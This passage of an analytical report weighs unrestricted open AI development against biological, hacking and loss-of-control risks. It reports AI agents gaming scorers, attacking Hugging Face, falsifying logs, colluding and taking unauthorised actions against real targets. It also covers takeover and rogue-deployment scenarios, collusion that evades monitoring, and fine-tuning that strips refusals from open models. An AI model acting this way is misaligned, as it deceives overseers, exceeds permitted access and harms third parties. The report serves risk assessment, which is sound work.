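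Anthropic says the cases are evidence of researchers with links to hostile states evading its controls, "not of the imminence" of biological threats that Claude makes worse. It searched 30 days of activity associated with such states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check its interpretation of the cases because it withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

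Anthropic could detect this activity partly because it hosts Claude, as CBS News points out. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation it described. But in the first case, according to Anthropic's own account, the platform's operator regained access within days of a ban and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

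People directed the research in all five cases. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project or releasing a disease.

### Whether to wait for harmful examples

Zuckerberg's plan to change strategy on biology if harmful examples emerge works only if the first examples are small. Alexander predicts that a minor attack would come first, but this would require someone to attempt an attack before AI becomes much more helpful to attackers, and other people to notice.

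If attempts occur independently at an average rate of *a* per year, and the interval lasts *T* years, the chance that nobody makes one is e^(−*aT*). The values below are only illustrations.

| Average number of attempts | No attempt in a six-month interval | No attempt in a two-year interval |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 78% | 37% |
| Two a year | 37% | 2% |
| Ten a year | Less than 1% | Almost 0% |

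Biological attacks are rare, which is reassuring in other ways but makes an early warning less likely. Alexander expects attempts to become more frequent, which would improve the chance of a warning but also mean more attacks.

An attempt also serves as a warning only if investigators discover that AI helped. They might not find out if the attacker ran a model offline and destroyed the computer, or if the attack failed so completely that nobody noticed it.

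Waiting is easier to defend for biological agents that don't spread from person to person, because the first attack would probably be limited. The first successful attack with a contagious disease could already be catastrophic.

Acting too early also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information people use to create a biological weapon is also used to create an antidote or vaccine. A filter that blocks too many questions about viruses would therefore slow some of the people working on treatments.

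Governments can avoid part of this dilemma by looking for evidence other than deaths. They could tighten rules if a new trial showed that beginners with AI completed dangerous kinds of work far more often than those without it, or if police found that AI had helped a group overcome a serious obstacle. A large trial would cost far less than a pandemic, and researchers could repeat it whenever models improved substantially.

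### Controlling materials as well as models

Zuckerberg wants governments to focus on controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) offers some support for this. In it, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model one small step on a long pathway to an attack. An attacker would still need materials, a working weapon and a way to release it.

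The best-known physical control is DNA synthesis screening. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, some of which check orders against known dangerous sequences and may also check who the customer is. Screening can stop an attacker whether they learned from an AI model, a textbook or a university course, and it doesn't restrict anyone who wants to run Kimi K3 at home.

In autumn 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. According to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise".

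Even strict national rules leave gaps. A customer turned away by one supplier may find another in a country that doesn't require screening. Screening also recognises known threats better than new ones, and according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI can already design novel biological threats. Some people already work with dangerous agents and don't need to order anything. In the second of Anthropic's cases, the scientist's research group probably had samples of the virus.

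For these reasons RAND recommends four layers of defence: controlling access to information, keeping materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly while tracing whoever was responsible. If each layer independently stopped 90 per cent of attackers, one in 10,000 would get past all four.

Free access to AI would remove much of the first layer, since Guerra's team found it easy and cheap to strip the safeguards from open models. If that layer disappeared completely, one attacker in 1,000 would get through the other three, ten times as many as before. Early detection would also be harder, because no provider could watch for suspicious requests. These numbers are illustrative, and real layers aren't independent. A skilled insider might get past several at once, and a careless amateur might fail at all of them.

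Governments can strengthen the other layers whatever they decide about open models. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and try to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

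Developers could still release open-weight models under an exception for biology. They could leave the most hazardous biology out of a model's training data, publish the model's weights, and offer the missing abilities to vetted scientists through hosted access. Anthropic has concluded that such vetting is the only safe way to provide its most advanced biological capabilities. Supporters of unrestricted development could welcome this arrangement as a voluntary choice but would have to oppose making it compulsory.

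But filtering general models wouldn't cover specialised ones. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genetic data to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively small model can do this kind of work with good biological data. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs could therefore miss some of the models that matter most for biology.

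## Whether many separate AI systems would keep one another in check

Hacking and biological attacks usually start with a person who wants to do harm, but AI systems could also act harmfully when nobody wants them to. Unrestricted development would have to be safe in both cases. If anyone could run and alter the most capable models, no authority could monitor or shut down all of them, so much of the protection would have to come from other AI systems.

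In an essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues that people's AI agents would have different goals and keep one another in check, much as people balance one another's power. If one agent started stealing computing power, its victims' agents could notice the theft, block it and warn others. To take control of society, that agent would have to defeat all the others, whereas a single system that ran everything would face no such resistance if it went wrong.

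For this to work, several things have to be true:

- most agents serve their owners
- they don't all fail in the same way at the same time
- they don't side with one another against people
- no system becomes much stronger than the rest combined

### Whether adoption would prove that agents are loyal

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. Zuckerberg wants agents aligned with their users rather than with the company that made them. He complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Many users would share his annoyance. Giving users more say would fix the problem of a model that follows its developer's values too closely, but not the problem of a model that pursues something neither its developer nor its user wants.

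He expects agents to be loyal because disloyal ones wouldn't sell. He argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, developers must have "solved alignment to individuals' interests".

Mass use would expose many faults, and people would soon stop using an agent that regularly emptied their bank accounts. But people readily adopt products that are only mostly reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, although those systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

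Suppose an agent seriously betrays its owner once in every million tasks. Someone who gives it ten tasks a day has less than a 4 per cent chance of experiencing a betrayal in ten years, and could sensibly recommend the agent to a friend. Two billion such users would experience about 20,000 betrayals a day.

Developers could find and fix a fault that showed up 20,000 times a day. They would have much more trouble finding one that appeared only in new conditions, such as when agents controlled enough equipment that people could no longer switch them off. They would learn little about such a fault from years of satisfied customers, because those conditions would never have arisen. Tests may also miss it, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

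Adoption also tells us nothing about the systems that worry Zuckerberg most. He writes that any AI engaged in improving itself is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", so we can't predict its behaviour from how well a personal assistant books flights.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, intending to keep each one isolated. Two investigators from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

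Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents did little to restrain one another. Of the 533 active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part, even though agents often recognised that it was outside their task. The investigators describe one agent that refused altogether. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. Some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the group. At least one check worked. When an agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative. The first agent complied, but the attack continued.

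Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected that a few agents had broken out separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gives her personal view that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. She thinks agents will probably soon be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running secretly on the company's computers. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them.

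One reader asked how a takeover would happen, and another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks. An agent optimizing only for a good score can still do a lot of damage, as Hugging Face found. But these agents did little to hide from people, and they would have to avoid discovery for months to take over a company. Cotra's forecast is reasonable grounds for better monitoring, but it is one person's judgement and depends on abilities that nobody had demonstrated when she wrote.

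### Other incidents in 2026

Other developers besides OpenAI had this problem. Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three companies, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Chan and Ortutay report that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, cited such incidents, including the hack by Meta's own model, and asked why Meta thinks anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

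AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge. Its *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions by the models against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance.

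These incidents show that skilled, well-funded organisations can lose control of their agents without noticing immediately. AISI discovered the problem because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it then stopped every run within an hour. A hobbyist with an open model would probably have no such monitoring and nobody to respond to an alert. This weighs against unrestricted development, which would not require anyone to monitor their systems.

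These incidents are much weaker evidence about ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off filters against hacking. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their targets were real. OpenAI's incident mostly involved a research model that the company never intended to release. Few private individuals could afford to run tens of thousands of agents at once.

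The attack on Hugging Face is also a poor test of Zuckerberg's theory. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of that research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all trying to pass the same kind of test. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to work together in certain situations, which may explain some of the cooperation. A bank's agent and a borrower's agent would have conflicting goals, so they may be less likely to cooperate.

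Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a different developer's model, in its investigation, which is a small example of the kind of check Zuckerberg wants. But the incident shows that having many separate agents is not enough by itself, because the agents involved formed a coalition within days even though their developer meant to keep them apart.

### When copies fail together

Suppose each of ten agents has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain kind of attack. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. If all ten run on the same model, and that model either detects the attack or doesn't, the chance that all ten miss it is still 20 per cent. The chance that at least one agent detects an attack therefore depends much more on the number of different models than on the number of owners.

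AISI's results are mildly encouraging here, because they suggest that different models misbehave at different rates. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in about a fifth of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in about one in 35, and the other five models in none. But those five may have been less capable, and the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

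Unrestricted development wouldn't necessarily produce much variety among AI systems. Few organisations can train a frontier model, so millions of owners would probably run the same few models. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that favours open-source AI, told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit. He wants as much competition as possible. Zuckerberg wants to protect distillation, in which a new model is trained on the outputs of an older one. This could make rival companies' models more alike if the new model picks up the older one's weaknesses along with its skills.

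Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI to read them. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, although the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. One AI can check another only if it doesn't share the other's faults and the other can't alter the records.

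### When agents cooperate against people

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have compatible goals but get in one another's way. They conflict when their goals clash, and they collude when they cooperate in a way that harms others. Competition can reduce collusion but increase conflict. For example, if thousands of investors' agents all sell at the first sign of trouble, they may cause a crash together even though each is acting in its owner's interest.

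One of the report's case studies of collusion is the German petrol market, where many stations let software set their prices. Economists found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose when both appeared to use such software, but not when only one did. Margins could rise this way without any agreement between the owners.

A standard economic model shows when this kind of collusion can last. Suppose *n* sellers charge a high price and share a total profit of 1 in each round. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, but then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If profit in the next round is worth *δ* times as much as profit now, sticking to the high price is worth 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)), compared with 1 for undercutting. Collusion can therefore last if

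*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Collusion between two sellers requires a *δ* of at least 0.5, while collusion among a hundred requires at least 0.99. More competitors therefore make collusion harder, as Zuckerberg would expect. But software agents may deal with one another every minute, and a minute's delay hardly reduces the value of a profit, so *δ* can be very close to 1. Collusion could then be worthwhile even for a hundred agents, provided they could tell when one of them had stopped colluding. The same reasoning applies if agents gain freedom from supervision by withholding reports from their owners.

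*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested whether AI agents that make market decisions collude less when told they will be monitored. Telling them that someone would monitor their behaviour, their written reasoning or both generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, agents whose instructions implicitly encouraged collusion colluded significantly more when told that someone would monitor their reasoning, yet that reasoning looked no more suspicious to the AI models that graded it.

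Those graders were small models, which may have missed signs that a stronger model would catch. The instructions in that case also encouraged collusion, so the result doesn't show that agents will collude unprompted. It does suggest that an owner can't rely on reading an agent's reasoning to tell whether it is colluding.

Competition law helps control collusion among people by letting officials investigate companies and reward those that confess. A similar arrangement for AI might pay one company to look for misconduct by another company's AI agents. People could set this up voluntarily under unrestricted development, but the companies with the most to hide could decline to take part.

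### A system that gets too far ahead

Competitors can check one another only while they are roughly comparable in strength. Zuckerberg himself worries about this, writing that a self-improving AI might find ways to get at least 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then be stronger than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power.

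If a system uses a share *s* of the world's computing power and is *k* times as efficient as all the others, its share of effective capacity is

*ks*/(*ks* + 1 − *s*)

It matches all the rest when *s* is 1/(*k* + 1), which is just under 1 per cent if *k* is 100.

| Share of the world's computing power | Effective share if twice as efficient | If 10 times | If 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
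| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

Zuckerberg says that a laboratory can't avoid self-improving AI, because it would fall behind laboratories that use it. He proposes that laboratories and cloud companies devote enough computing power to self-improvement to stay competitive, and the large majority to people's own goals. But if 5 per cent went to a self-improving system that became 100 times as efficient as everything else, the 95 per cent that people direct would make up only 16 per cent of effective capacity.

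Developers could solve this by giving everyone's agents the same improvement, which would bring the human-directed share back to 95 per cent. But people's agents would then run on methods invented by a system that, by Zuckerberg's account, pursues its own goals. Someone would have to check those methods for hidden faults before billions of people depended on them.

Rivals might also catch up. If a second system with another 5 per cent of computing power made the same discovery, each would have about 46 per cent of effective capacity, and neither would have more than everyone else combined. Zuckerberg expects AI innovations to spread within months and suggests that several laboratories could achieve self-improvement at around the same time. That would prevent a single winner but wouldn't put people in charge. He accepts that it is unclear whether people could rely on AI systems they don't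 direct.

The hundredfold gain is hypothetical, and Zuckerberg doesn't claim that anyone is close to it. Greater effective capacity also might not bring equal power, because a system that thinks a hundred times as fast still has to wait for somebody to build a factory or deliver chips, and people might cut off its electricity. A system with a twofold advantage and a tenth of the world's computing power would have less than a fifth of effective capacity, so ordinary improvements wouldn't upset the balance. The danger depends on one system making a large gain faster than rivals can copy it.

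Zuckerberg wants laboratories to watch what self-improving systems are trying to do and to coordinate if they see signs of harm. These are sensible precautions, but they would be voluntary if development were unrestricted. A laboratory could break its promise about computing power, and nobody would have the right to inspect its machines. Platformer criticizes Zuckerberg more broadly for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power when it is also a question of whether anyone can control the systems. His proposal for self-improving AI addresses control, but it depends on laboratories cooperating when they have strong commercial reasons not to.

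### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if every agent were loyal and no system got far ahead. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits Kulveit and colleagues with introducing the idea of "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They argue that AI could permanently deprive humanity of influence through many small steps, without a sudden seizure of power. Such a permanent loss of influence would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

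Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of that work, companies and governments have less reason to serve them. Competition speeds up this shift to AI. A freight company whose manager reads every contract will lose customers to one whose AI agents sign contracts in seconds, if the agents are good enough. The manager then has to stop reading contracts or go out of business. Zuckerberg relies on this same competition for safety, and it is most intense when the competitors are evenly matched.

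His partial answer is that computing power will be limited however intelligent AI becomes, so using it for valuable inventions may make more sense than automating existing jobs. People would then still have work, but the pay could be low if machines were cheap enough, and having a job doesn't guarantee any influence over how a society runs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, guesses that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions and give people more effective control over their lives. For example, a patient who lets a reliable machine choose the dose of a drug may gain control over their health. This argument is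 good where people can check the results and take the decision back. It is less persuasive when applied to an entire government, because citizens might no longer be able to take those decisions back.

Part of the same reply is that people could deal with these problems as they emerge, and they might well do so. Voters who saw their wages fall would complain long before they lost the vote, and a gradual process leaves more time to act than a sudden attack does. But people's bargaining power would shrink as the problem grew, so responding early would be much easier than responding late.

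*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment or political conflict could disrupt the companies and supply chains that AI development depends on. This might give people another chance to change course, though the disruption would also do serious harm.

Some possible remedies would be compatible with free access to AI. A government could tax AI companies or give every citizen shares in them, so that people kept an income when their work was no longer needed. A rule that only humans may make certain decisions, such as dismissing a judge or ordering an arrest, would limit how people could use their AI systems but not which systems they could own. Requiring companies to slow down enough for people to follow what their AI agents were doing would be harder to reconcile with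 unrestricted development, and companies in countries without such a rule would have an advantage.

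## What evidence would show that catastrophe is unlikely

Nobody can safely test unrestricted development by trying it, because a failed test could be the catastrophe. Supporters who think the risk is low have to base that forecast on smaller claims, many of which people can check without giving everyone a frontier model.

### The premises behind a low forecast

Suppose a supporter forecasts that *p*, the yearly chance of catastrophe, would stay below a limit *L*. The forecast needs seven premises:

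1. Anyone can run and alter models up to a stated level of ability, and a stated number of people do.
2. In a typical year, no more than *m* of those people try to cause a catastrophe or make an error grave enough to cause one.
3. With a model's help, each attempt or error has at most a chance *u* of causing a catastrophe if nobody stops it.
4. Defences arrive soon enough to stop all but a share *f* of the attempts and errors that would otherwise cause one.
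5. The yearly chance that AI systems permanently escape human control is no more than *c*.
6. The total risk, roughly *m* × *u* × *f* + *c*, is below *L*.
7. All of this stays true as models improve.

The first premise matters because a forecast about Muse Glimmer tells us little about a world in which everyone can download GPT-6 Astra.

To see how demanding the rest are, suppose the limit is 0.1 per cent a year. If there are ten attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding without defences, and defences stop 99 per cent of those that would have succeeded, the risk from people is 0.1 per cent. That leaves no room for any risk from loss of control. If a stronger model then doubles the number of attempts, their chance of success and the share that gets past the defences, the risk from people rises eightfold, to about 0.8 per cent.

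Studies are relevant to every premise except the value of *L*, which no study can determine because it depends on how much risk people should be allowed to impose on one another.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ability and users | Tests of models that the testers have deliberately altered; download counts | Cheap fine-tuning takes a model above the stated level |
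| 2. Few attempts and grave errors | Police and intelligence records; providers' logs; accident reports | Investigators repeatedly find more than *m* in a year |
| 3. Low chance of success | Randomised trials with current models | People with AI complete the dangerous steps far more often than *u* allows |
| 4. Timely defences | Timed drills; records of how fast people install repairs | Attackers are regularly ready before defenders |
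| 5. Human control | Tests in which agents could break rules unnoticed; incident reports | Agents regularly evade monitoring and survive attempts to shut them down |
| 6. Total below the limit | A calculation that carries through the uncertainty in each number | Even the low end of the range exceeds *L* |
| 7. Still true of stronger models | Forecasts published before each new model and checked afterwards | New models keep exceeding the forecasts |

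Some of this evidence exists. The 2025 novice trial is relevant to the third premise, but only for that year's models. On the fourth premise, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes to create working attacks before users received the update. On the seventh, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardened network, but two did.

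The second premise is hardest to check for open models, which give the freest access. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for suspicious projects, as Anthropic did. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to track how far open models spread, how people use them and what effects they have. Grave errors are just as hard to count. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

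### Why a clean record proves little

Supporters of open models often point out, correctly, that nobody has caused a catastrophe with one. This is some evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, but only a little, and we can calculate how much.

If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). A rate is hard to believe if it would have made the clean record very unlikely. Statisticians often draw the line at 5 per cent. Since e^(−3) is about 5 per cent, the highest rate that remains believable, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is about

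*r* = 3/*n*

| Length of clean record | Rates it excludes |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Above about 9 a year |
| 3 years | Above about 1 a year |
| 30 years | Above about 10% a year |
| 300 years | Above about 1% a year |
| 3,000 years | Above about 0.1% a year |

Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates that hardly anyone has proposed. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent a year would take about 300 years without one, and the people with access, the defences and above all the models would have to stay the same throughout. The period in the first row is roughly how long people have been able to download Kimi K3.

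The absence of catastrophic misuse so far is evidence of safety, but it is too weak to change anyone's estimate much, especially about the newest models. Özcan and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Three years without a catastrophe had a 73 per cent chance of happening in the first case and almost a 100 per cent chance in the second, so that person should now put the chance of the lower figure at 58 per cent instead of 50.

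### Near misses, trials and tests of parts

Engineers who work on rare disasters have the same problem, so they learn what they can from smaller events. If a country's nuclear plants have twenty serious faults a year and one such fault in a thousand leads to a meltdown, the expected rate is one meltdown every fifty years. If the plants began having forty faults a year, engineers could see that the risk had risen without waiting for a meltdown.

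The "one in a thousand" figure is hard to establish from near misses alone. By the same rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 faults without a meltdown. They usually estimate it instead by finding out which protections each fault got past and testing those separately.

Suppose an attack has to get past three layers of defence. If each layer lets through no more than one attack in ten, and they fail independently, no more than one in a thousand gets past all three. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 complete attacks, all unsuccessful, but only 117 if each layer were tested separately with 39 attacks. Researchers could therefore learn about very small risks in months.

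Testing each layer separately reduces the number of tests needed only if the layers fail independently. If whatever defeats the first layer also defeats the others, one attack in ten succeeds, and no number of separate tests would reveal this. Testing parts separately can also overstate the risk. In the novice trial, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 stages but did slightly worse on the complete core sequence. Researchers therefore need some tests of the whole process, even if they can run only a few.

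Near misses are most useful as evidence when people record them, understand why they stopped short and can see how close they came. AISI's report on its agents' unauthorised actions does all three well. It found that some attempts failed only because a person was alert, which is worrying but also identifies a protection that people can strengthen. Unrestricted development would not require anyone to report near misses, so it would remove much of the evidence that could show it to be safe.

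### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to check the risks of an open release before it published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could and then tested it.

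In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asks whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in making known biological threats.

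Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that earn a reward.

They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

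For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked and gave it specialised questions. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

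The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
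| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Neither solved any | Not compared |

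The training helped much more in biology than in hacking. The original model never refused hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and web access rarely helped. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach a 75 per cent success rate on the professional puzzles. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

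OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, and the company released it.

### What the study leaves open

The study is a serious test of the first premise because it measured an altered model and gave the imagined attacker generous resources. But it can't establish the worst case. When a team trains a model hard, the result shows only that the model can do at least that much, and someone else may get further.

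*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* notes that ordinary tests can only put a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Altering the model raises that bound, but it is still a lower bound because there are many ways to alter a model. Even a standard fine-tuning attack can use different data, learning rates and numbers of steps, and Casper and colleagues list other methods, such as editing or pruning the model.

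Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their tools were basic. They also didn't try restoring the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. When they checked whether the filtering had worked, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without the same reduction in biological data. The filter may therefore have offered little protection. They also offer a more hopeful interpretation, that attackers might gain little by adding such data later.

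The tests also measured the danger only indirectly. A model that answers questions about protocols may not help someone at a laboratory bench, so the trial with beginners is a useful complement.

The comparison with o3 has another weakness. OpenAI kept control of o3 but not of downloaded copies of gpt-oss, so the two models can carry different risks even if they have the same abilities.

OpenAI invited outsiders to comment on the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine, while METR's table lists eight. The scope was narrow, since OpenAI had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

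METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI never published clear criteria for High. The company said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders could see that the altered model mostly scored below o3, but they couldn't tell how close it came to a score that would have stopped the release.

The results were also soon outdated. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Within a year, Kimi K3, an open model, had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a different network. Wallace and colleagues had warned that, at the current pace of progress, even small open models might reach the High capability level.

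### Marginal risk

A later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. This is a claim about marginal risk, not total risk. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate about open models in 2024.

There is a strong case for judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. If an attacker can already download a model that is just as useful for the attack, withholding another one protects nobody, and honest users lose whatever the new model does better. Without this comparison, almost any source of knowledge would seem dangerous. A chemistry textbook contains facts that a poisoner could use, but removing it from a library that has ten similar ones wouldn't make the town any safer.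 This standard also requires critics to show that AI contributed to a harm and wasn't merely present.

Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten releases each raise the existing risk by 10 per cent, together they multiply it by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, so a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent becomes 0.26 per cent. If the limit were 0.2 per cent, the eighth release would cross it, even though its developer could truthfully say, as the first developer did, that the model raised the existing risk by only a tenth.

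| Releases that each add 10% | Total risk compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 6.7 times |

This happens only if each release adds to the risk. If one developer publishes a model that adds 10 per cent and nine others publish equivalents, the total may rise by little more than 10 per cent. The danger comes from a series of models that are each slightly better than the last, which is how AI has usually progressed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

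In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach for relying on "a moving target". They note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Those models then added to what people could already do, so a developer that skips the tests can raise the baseline against which a more careful rival judges its own release.

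The baseline has since moved a long way. GLM-5.2, released ten months after gpt-oss, refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, and its developer published no safety framework for it, according to The Next Web. A company that compared a new model with GLM-5.2 could pass at a level that might have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model in 2025.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for example by comparing every release with what people could do in January 2025. Each developer would then have to count the risk added by everyone's earlier releases as well as its own. People exposed to the risk care about the total, though this may seem unfair to a later developer who added no more than the first.

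Wallace and colleagues didn't maliciously fine-tune the three open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do in an attacker's hands. The true gap between gpt-oss and its rivals was therefore probably smaller than the one they measured, which makes their conclusion about gpt-oss more cautious. But without that fine-tuning, they didn't establish how dangerous the existing models were.

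### How many open models get suitable tests

Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

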